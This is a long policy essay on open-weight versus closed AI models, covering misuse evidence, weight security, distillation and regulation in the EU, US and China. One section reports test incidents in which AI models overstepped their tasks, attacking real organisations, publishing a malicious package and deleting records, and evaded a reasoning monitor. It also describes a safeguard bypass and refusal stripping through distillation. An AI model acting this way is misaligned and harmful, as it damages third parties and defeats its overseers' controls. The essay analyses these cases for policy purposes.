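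A trial with novices gives this reply some support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks similar to steps in virus research. About 5% of those with access to language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the group with models did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, and the models used are now more than a year old.

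Physical obstacles reduce the number of people who could succeed, but they do not speed up defence after an attack. The two positions are compatible because open models could lead to many cyberattacks, most of which victims recover from, and very few biological attacks, one of which might kill millions. Amodei's concern is strongest if models can guide a novice through the laboratory work. If they cannot, checks on laboratories and on companies that sell synthetic DNA would stop many attackers, whether or not the model's weights were public.

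Withholding dangerous knowledge also hinders defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, because most hospitals and health agencies do not need a model that can help make a virus more dangerous.

### Data that would settle it

For hacking, the most useful figure would be how long it takes to install a fix after a flaw is discovered, measured separately for large companies, small firms, hospitals and devices that nobody maintains. Early access for defenders would remove much of the danger if most important systems were fixed within the four to seven months before open models catch up, but not if hospitals and water companies usually took a year.

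Researchers would also need to know whether criminals exploit a flaw more often once open models can exploit it. They could take flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit but earlier open models could not, and compare them with similar flaws that none of these models can exploit. If attacks using the first group rose sharply after Z.ai published the weights, and attacks using the second group did not, open release would be a likely cause. Closed models that improved at the same time could also explain the rise, so it would help to use flaws that closed models could already exploit months before the release. ExploitBench's 41 tasks are too few for this comparison, and all concern one piece of software.

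Measuring the benefit to defenders would require counting the flaws that small teams find and fix with open models but could not have found with a closed one. Z.ai could provide some of the data by publishing how many reports from its scanning programme led to fixes.

Biological attacks are too rare to draw conclusions from, and nobody should wait for more of them. Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with each new generation of open models, with refusals removed, and include trained biologists as well as novices. A large rise in the number of people who complete the harmless tasks would show that the difficulty of the physical steps no longer gives much protection. Governments can measure defences by running exercises that time how long it takes to detect an unfamiliar virus, produce a treatment or vaccine, and deliver it to most of the population. They can also place test orders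 with DNA suppliers to see how many notice a dangerous sequence.

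## How secure are closed models?

Early access to a closed model protects defenders only while attackers have nothing equivalent. If someone steals the weights, defenders lose that advantage and may not know about the theft. Even without a theft, rivals can train on the model's answers and criminals can sign up as customers.

### Five levels of protection against theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to bribing staff or breaking in with guns. It draws on interviews with 32 specialists, including government security staff and employees of the leading AI companies. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

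| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Multi-step sign-in; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy; two independent layers of defence |
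| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Strength in one area of security doesn't make up for weakness in another, since even the best network security doesn't protect against a bribed engineer. But weights are easier to guard than most secrets because the files are so large. At one megabyte a second, a file the size of Kimi K3's would take 18 days to transfer, so a limit on outgoing traffic gives the security team time to notice a theft. RAND's specialists disagreed about whether such limits work and whether they would disrupt legitimate use.

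They disagreed even more about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A task force with more than 50 participants is now working on a technical standard for SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

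### The level laboratories have reached

In its *Risk Report: February 2026*, Anthropic says that it protects the weights of its stronger models against most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminals and corporate spies. This claim does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

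That last definition depends on access rather than skill, so it covers the employees best placed to steal a model. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so Anthropic may fall short of it in this respect. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the industry, nevertheless puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

Anthropic repeated these limits in August and added that no frontier developer can yet stop the most capable states, according to a security blogger's reading of the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic can't know its rivals' defences in detail, but its admission about its own is credible because the company gains nothing commercially by making it. Anthropic lists ten controls, including a second person's approval for access to weights and hourly sign-ins for privileged accounts. It withheld its caveats about six of them, so outsiders can't judge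 how well those six work.

Security has improved since the spring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concluded in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

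SL5 still looks distant. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic doubts that isolated networks, which SL5 requires, are feasible within one or two years. It also declines to promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

RAND knew of one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The two models, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, both spread after the developer had shared the weights outside the company. No theft from a leading closed laboratory has become publicly known since then, but this is only weak evidence of good security. Several of RAND's specialists noted that most of the major state operations they knew about had never become public.

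People have also used a closed model without permission and without taking its weights. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), members of a private online forum got into Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it, reportedly with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what is probably the same breach, citing Anthropic's later account that contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models. Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, which would not have been possible if the contractors had taken the weights.

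### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation transfers a closed model's abilities to another model without access to the closed model's weights. The copier sends the closed model many prompts, saves the answers and fine-tunes the other model until it produces similar ones. A good answer to a programming task can show which files the closed model opened, what it tried and how it corrected its mistakes, so it is more useful for training than most ordinary text on the subject. The copy is usually less capable than the original, and it may lack the original's safeguards because the copier can leave every refusal out of the training examples.

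Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if someone collects about 10,000 conversations and a model trained on them clearly improves at coding, hacking or biology. Five hundred accounts could collect that many with 20 conversations each, which would look like ordinary use.

To make Fable 5's output less useful for training, Anthropic shows users a summary of its reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase the notes it writes between actions. Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on conversations from its live service. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but that results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

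In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic argued that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and so lets Chinese developers partly evade US limits on chip exports. Amodei thinks distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's but not level with them.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Chinese officials had reportedly responded to the charge in talks in July by defending distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

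Both claims can be true. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, which is not in itself illegal. The American complaint is that competitors distil other companies' models, a practice that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict.

It is less clear how much distillation has helped. Reuters reported that one US official called it Washington's main explanation for China's progress, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. If the official is right, open models should fall further behind once American companies block distillation. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, that would suggest the Chinese developers rely mostly on their own work. But new chip restrictions could also widen the gap, which would make the effect of blocking distillation hard to isolate.

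Laboratories also have to protect what their researchers know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that training methods can leak through source code, a glimpse of a screen or a short conversation. A laboratory therefore can't secure them the way it can secure a single large file.

### Criminals as customers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and included espionage, fraud, surveillance of dissidents and biological misuse. Apart from one distillation case, the investigators found no misuse of Fable or the Mythos models.

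One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe. Its agents tested its malware against security products and, when one detected it, rewrote and retested the malware until it went undetected. The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

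Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used Claude to steal data and demand money to keep it private. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another intrusion, the attackers started with one stolen developer token and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

Anthropic stopped the activity in every case it describes, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with the authorities where appropriate. But in many cases it acted only after the attackers had stolen data. One attacker used a key stolen from an Anthropic customer, or one from another AI provider, for about three weeks.

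 Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from its rightful owner, which makes the thief harder to spot.

Anthropic published the cases it considered most notable, and no company can count the misuse it failed to detect. Detection also reduces privacy. Some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests, so Anthropic is moving towards keeping 30 days of data from its most capable models, including data from customers who had chosen to have none kept.

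Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its contractors' traffic without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic could still check for misuse afterwards by running another classifier over the conversations it had kept. The classifier flagged 62 conversations that weren't deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

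### Claude's attacks during cyber tests

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to its assessment of the incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

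All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company, in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its public products.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
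- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real. In most reruns from points in the same transcript, it carried on.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

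Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic took months to discover these incidents. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to the company that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. The fourth incident happened in January, about seven months before Anthropic found it.

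AISI saw similar behaviour in July, in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets without being told to. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The most serious was an attempt to hide malicious code in a contribution to an open-source project.

Anthropic has since added a monitor that blocks such actions before they happen, and reports that it reliably catches the behaviour seen in these incidents. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Another new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led it to classify the situation as not real. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

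The incidents are good evidence that developers of closed models don't always know what their models are doing. But Anthropic could search its records, tell the victims and change its test environments. If the models had been open and running on other people's machines, Anthropic would have had no transcripts to search.

### The June 2026 suspension

A government can also use a developer's control over a closed model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both, whether they were inside or outside the country. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the order also covered Anthropic's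 foreign employees.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Americans lost access even though the order did not apply to them, and security teams lost a tool they were using to find flaws.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If these findings are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic was judging its own product, but others can repeat the comparison.

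Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

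A developer can correct a closed model quickly. In this episode, the new filter applied to every Fable 5 user as soon as access returned. The episode also shows that customers can lose a model overnight because of a minor flaw. That risk may extend beyond Anthropic, since Sobhan reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

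### Evidence that would justify withholding weights

Weight security can be useful even if it is imperfect or temporary. In hacking, open models catch up within four to seven months, so a closed model's weights mainly need to stay secret for about that long. In biology, where defences take years to develop, the weights would need to stay secret for much longer.

An illustration shows how good security would have to be. Suppose n companies hold comparable models and each has an independent chance p of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them within L months is

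1 − (1 − p)^(nL/12)

If four companies each face a 5% yearly risk of having their model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft within six months is about 10%. If the yearly risk is 30%, the chance rises to 51%, and withholding the weights would then achieve much less.

Nobody outside the companies can currently estimate p. The best evidence would come from staged thefts. A company could place a dummy file as large as its real weights on the same systems, and an outside team with experience of state operations could try to steal it, sometimes with an employee's help. RAND's SL4 already calls for test attempts to extract the weights. The companies could give the full results to a government body such as CAISI and publish how far the attackers got and how long they went unnoticed.

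Detection time deserves particular attention because an outside tip exposed the contractors' access and another company's disclosure prompted the search that found Claude's attacks. Testers could also pose as criminals or distillers, open accounts and measure how many requests they can make before the developer stops them. That would provide the share of misuse that Anthropic catches, which is missing from its misuse report.

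The security required also depends on who might steal the model. Criminals might sell or publish the weights, with much the same effect as an open release. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues for SL3 for this reason, but accepts that real assurance would take SL5. A state would probably keep stolen weights to itself, so keeping the model closed could still protect the public from criminals after such a theft. If Anthropic's present security works as described, there is a reasonable case for keeping dangerous models closed to deny them to criminals, but little reason to expect that security to stop a determined state.

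## How laws and governments treat open models

Governments have the most control over an open model before its developer publishes the weights. After that, they can fine the developer, put pressure on hosting companies and prosecute people who misuse the model, but they cannot recall copies on private machines. A law's effectiveness therefore depends on when it applies and what triggers it. Some rules treat a model differently because anyone can download it. Others apply based on the model's capability, or on a rough substitute such as the amount of computation used in training.

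### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must normally also keep technical documentation for regulators and explain the model to companies that build on it. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

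Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and don't need a representative. To qualify, they have to publish the weights and describe the model's architecture and use, so outsiders can already see some of what the documentation would contain. The licence must also let anyone use, change and share the model. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or makes companies with many users ask for separate permission. Some open-weight models that anyone can download therefore get no exemption.

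The EU AI Act's exemption for open models ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities. The provider must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights does not meet any of these requirements, which is a good reason to end the exemption at that point.

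Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. According to the Act's preamble, this information is especially important when a developer plans an open release, because compliance may be harder to ensure afterwards. In principle, the Commission can therefore learn about a dangerous open model early enough to act.

The threshold measures computation, which is only loosely related to danger. A developer who distils a stronger model may reach the same ability with much less computation, and the Commission would then have to notice the model and designate it individually.

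### What the Code of Practice asks of open developers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider who doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

The code's safety chapter mostly treats open and closed models alike. Signatories agree to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Their safeguards have to withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, to a degree that depends on how they distribute the model. This standard is demanding for open developers because no known safeguard survives enough retraining. They would have to either show that the model is acceptably safe with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss, or keep the weights private.

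The code is more lenient about what happens after release. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the code recognises how hard open models are to monitor and encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. The code also suggests ways to learn about misuse without seeing users' requests, such as collecting reports from users, paying people to find flaws, and searching public forums, code repositories and known malware for signs of the model. Developers must protect the weights from theft only until they publish or delete them.

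Signatories also promise to report serious incidents within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm. The developer of an open model may never learn of an incident on someone else's machines, and can then comply fully without reporting it.

### European enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The rules also cover non-European providers, and the Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the European market.

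These powers weaken quickly after an open release, because an order to withdraw the model ends only the official download. The fine deters a company with European customers more than it deters one that only uploads files.

The EU also has few people to enforce these rules. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for enforcement, started by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

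The Digital Omnibus amendments took effect on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes them as the first formal changes to the Act, and the delay to rules on high-risk AI systems as the most consequential. The delay affects uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but does not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

A change to the AI Office's role matters more for open models. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the amendments clarify how the office supervises products whose maker also developed the underlying model. If Mistral builds an assistant on its own open model, the AI Office is generally responsible. If another company builds one on Mistral's model, supervision usually falls to national authorities, which many countries have been slow to set up. Only eight member states had named their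 contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Open release tends to lead to products built by other companies, so national authorities, the weaker part of the system, will supervise much of what people build with open models.

### American policy from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. The agency had found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if the added risk from open weights became serious enough.

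President Trump's administration was more enthusiastic about open models. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. Under the plan, developers decide whether to publish their models, and the government should create a supportive environment for open models, for example by making it easier for start-ups and academics to rent computing power.

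Neither document set up a way to examine a dangerous model before release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, did so on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order requires agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence for publishing a model.

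The order's test depends on capability and does not mention open weights, but the framework for carrying it out also considers whether a model is open. The White House showed the framework to companies on 4 August, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it defines a covered model as closed, state of the art and a risk to national security. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after their release. At the same meetings, officials told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The White House still had not published the framework by 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) says outsiders did not know which models it covers.

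### The argument over the exclusion

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026) of Georgetown University argues that the US government's AI risk review should include open models. MacCarthy's example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would apparently put that version outside the review. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing 1.1 and exempting 1.2 because of a business decision about weights.

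He also answers the objection that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. He argues that closed models can lose theirs too, through distillation or fine-tuning. This is true but understates the difference, because only the developer of a closed model can watch for either. A better answer is that reviewers could test a copy with its safeguards removed, which would be close to the version attackers get.

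There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. An open developer cannot respond to a bad result by adding filters or restricting access, so a voluntary review of open models could easily become the licensing requirement that the order forbids. MacCarthy himself calls the framework "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or other intervention.

The government could learn from a review even without the power to block a release. Thirty days' notice of what an open model can do would let it warn hospitals and software makers before attackers have the weights. Notice is more useful for open models than for closed ones because nobody can withdraw an open model after release, but the present framework provides it only for closed models.

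Other parts of the order still help after a release because they work the same way whether the attacker's model is open or closed, American or Chinese. The order directs agencies to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better access to security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

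### Proposals to ban Chinese models

The voluntary review was unlikely to reach developers in China, so officials have considered other measures. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists several: making American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability for breaches, adding the developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, applying technology supply chain rules, and officially advising companies not to use the models.

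Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June 2026 a panel of agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said sanctions were "on the table". By mid-October the government had neither listed the developers of open models over distillation nor imposed a general ban. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a narrower approach that relies on technical defences against distillation, limits on government purchases, and support for American competitors.

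The Entity List legally restricts what people may send to a listed company. It does not directly forbid anyone to download what the company has published, so its effect on downloads would come mainly from businesses' reluctance to deal with a listed developer. Axios, however, describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access without a licence.

Supply-chain rules fit the purpose better, because they let the Commerce Department prohibit transactions involving technology from a foreign adversary. The department used them in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. People who already had the software could keep using it, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working as well as before.

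MacCarthy argues that a ban could still achieve a lot. Most people get open models from a platform such as Hugging Face or use them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would make a dangerous model harder to find and unattractive to ordinary businesses. He accepts that it would not bind hosts and users in other countries, and thinks the remedy is to cooperate with China on a few narrow dangers.

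This would probably stop casual users, but they are not the main threat from the largest models. Organised groups can rent machines abroad or use stolen accounts, and they need to obtain the weights only once. The measure would mostly burden legitimate users. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* reports that open models, some of them Chinese, handle about a quarter of AT&T's AI use, and that the company expects that share to reach 80%. A ban on one model that had failed a published test would be much easier to defend than a ban on every model from one country, because it would be based on what the model can do.

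### What export controls can reach

US export regulations generally do not cover software that is freely available online. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule excluded published weights, as the forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out. A developer could therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them worldwide. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

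In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to suspend two closed models, which showed that the department could act without a general rule. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a hosted model's reply to someone abroad is an export. The government might try a similar letter to stop an American developer from publishing weights, but the letter would have to arrive before the release and would not affect a model published in Shanghai.

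Just Security argues that applying controls to open models more generally would require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access. It also argues that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The clearest is computing power, because chips are physical objects made by a few companies. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to WDBO's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

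Export controls on chips make computing power harder to get, which could delay the next open model and give defenders more time, but they don't affect models already released. They also apply regardless of whether a model is open or how capable tests show it to be. A Chinese company training a harmless translation model faces the same chip shortage as one training a hacking model.

### California and New York

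California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the main American law that binds developers of open frontier models. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and makes no exception for open weights. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights, a requirement that no longer applies to a model once its weights are published.

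The law's requirements depend on computation and revenue. A developer can face penalties for breaking its promises, but the law does not require models to pass any test or give the state power to block a release.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed this ban, which could have stopped an open release.

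The White House wants Congress to override many state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) describes the recommendations it published in March 2026 as short on detail. In June, members of both parties circulated a draft bill that would temporarily suspend certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress overrode both of these laws without replacing them, an American developer could publish a frontier model's weights with no AI-specific duty to report anything. Even with these laws, the reporting rules have gaps. Axios found in September that state laws did not cover the incident at Hugging Face, and that the country had no public standard for reporting such incidents.

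### China's two aims

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, disagrees with observers who took this as a promise that China would keep publishing its best models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he points out that Xi turned next to security and "controllability", and ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. The phrase about openness also appears in a 2017 government plan, which predates today's language models.

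Webster concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. He has no doubt that it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. It might use its list of technologies that companies need permission to export, which has included recommendation algorithms since 2020. Because officials allowed the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster infers that they did not consider them an unacceptable risk.

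They also had reasons to welcome open models, which bring Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and staff to start-ups, and undercut expensive American competitors. Open models also suit companies with too few chips to serve all their users.

Webster thinks the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to turn against open models because dissidents can use them, although many people expect it to. He reasons that anyone trying to reach a large audience in China still has to use platforms that check identities and monitor users. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change the Party's position. If he is right, China's policy depends in practice on how capable the models are, but nobody outside the government knows the threshold, and it may not exist yet.

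China's written rules mainly govern services. The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, whether the models are open or closed. They were not written to govern the publication of weights for foreigners to download. *Beyond the Binary* describes them as focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

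Guidance from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, addresses open models more directly. According to Tse and colleagues, it recommends that developers and open-source communities work together on rules for disclosing risks, prohibiting certain uses and clarifying who is responsible for security. The guidance is advisory, and any prohibitions would depend on the people who download a model respecting them. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers reportedly used one.

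### One release under three sets of rules

Suppose a start-up in Shanghai uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model that matches the best closed models at hacking. It publishes the weights on an American website under a free licence. Cloud companies in Frankfurt, Ohio and Beijing each offer the model to local customers through a chatbot. The table shows the main AI-specific duties that would apply in December 2026.

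| Who | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer in Shanghai | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, appoint a representative | No federal duty; reports to California if the state can enforce its law | No published test for releasing weights; officials can intervene |
| The local cloud company | Tell users they are talking to an AI and label its output | No general federal duty | Control content and protect users; often assess security and register with the authorities |
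| A company that retrains the model | Duties for its changes, if it uses more than a third of the original computation | California's duties, if the company counts as a frontier developer | The cloud company's duties, if it serves the public |
| Someone running a private copy | Criminal law only, for personal use | Criminal law only | Criminal and internet laws |

The strict duties in the European column depend on a developer in Shanghai cooperating with regulators in Brussels. The developer could try to avoid these duties by excluding Europe in its licence, as Meta has done with some of its models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that built the model into a product anyway would count as the model's provider, and would have to assess the risks of a model it did not train and might know little about.

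In the United States, the only federal step before release would be the government's own testing. CAISI could test the model if the developer offered a hosted version first, as it did with Kimi K3, but the developer would not have to wait for the results. The Ohio company would have no general duty to check whether the model had failed.

Suppose that a week after the release, researchers show that the model can take over hospital networks. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw it. US officials could ask the website to remove the files, or start the slower process of prohibiting transactions. Chinese authorities could probably act fastest, because the developer and one of the hosts are under their jurisdiction. If all three acted, most businesses would lose access within weeks.

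A gang that had downloaded the weights on the first day would be unaffected, as would a host in a country with no AI law. None of the three systems requires anyone to look for such copies. The EU's and California's reporting rules also don't require the developer to warn hospitals directly. The private user is most likely to cause the harm but has lighter duties than the developer and the public hosts, who are easy to find. Only the EU has a general legal duty to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks before publication; elsewhere, that depends largely on officials' discretion and developers' voluntary release frameworks.

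## Proposals for deciding what to release and how

Developers of open models mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe to publish. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in 2025 for extra safety tests, and that within weeks of its release DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Several proposals would replace developers' own judgement with agreed rules. They differ mainly over who has to prove what, and over what to do with a model that is neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous.

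### How the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework sets a threshold

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 adapts an earlier one for frontier models, which assumed that a developer could limit access, monitor use and reverse a release. Tse and colleagues keep two ideas from it. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger precautions. To judge where an open model stands, the developer considers four things:

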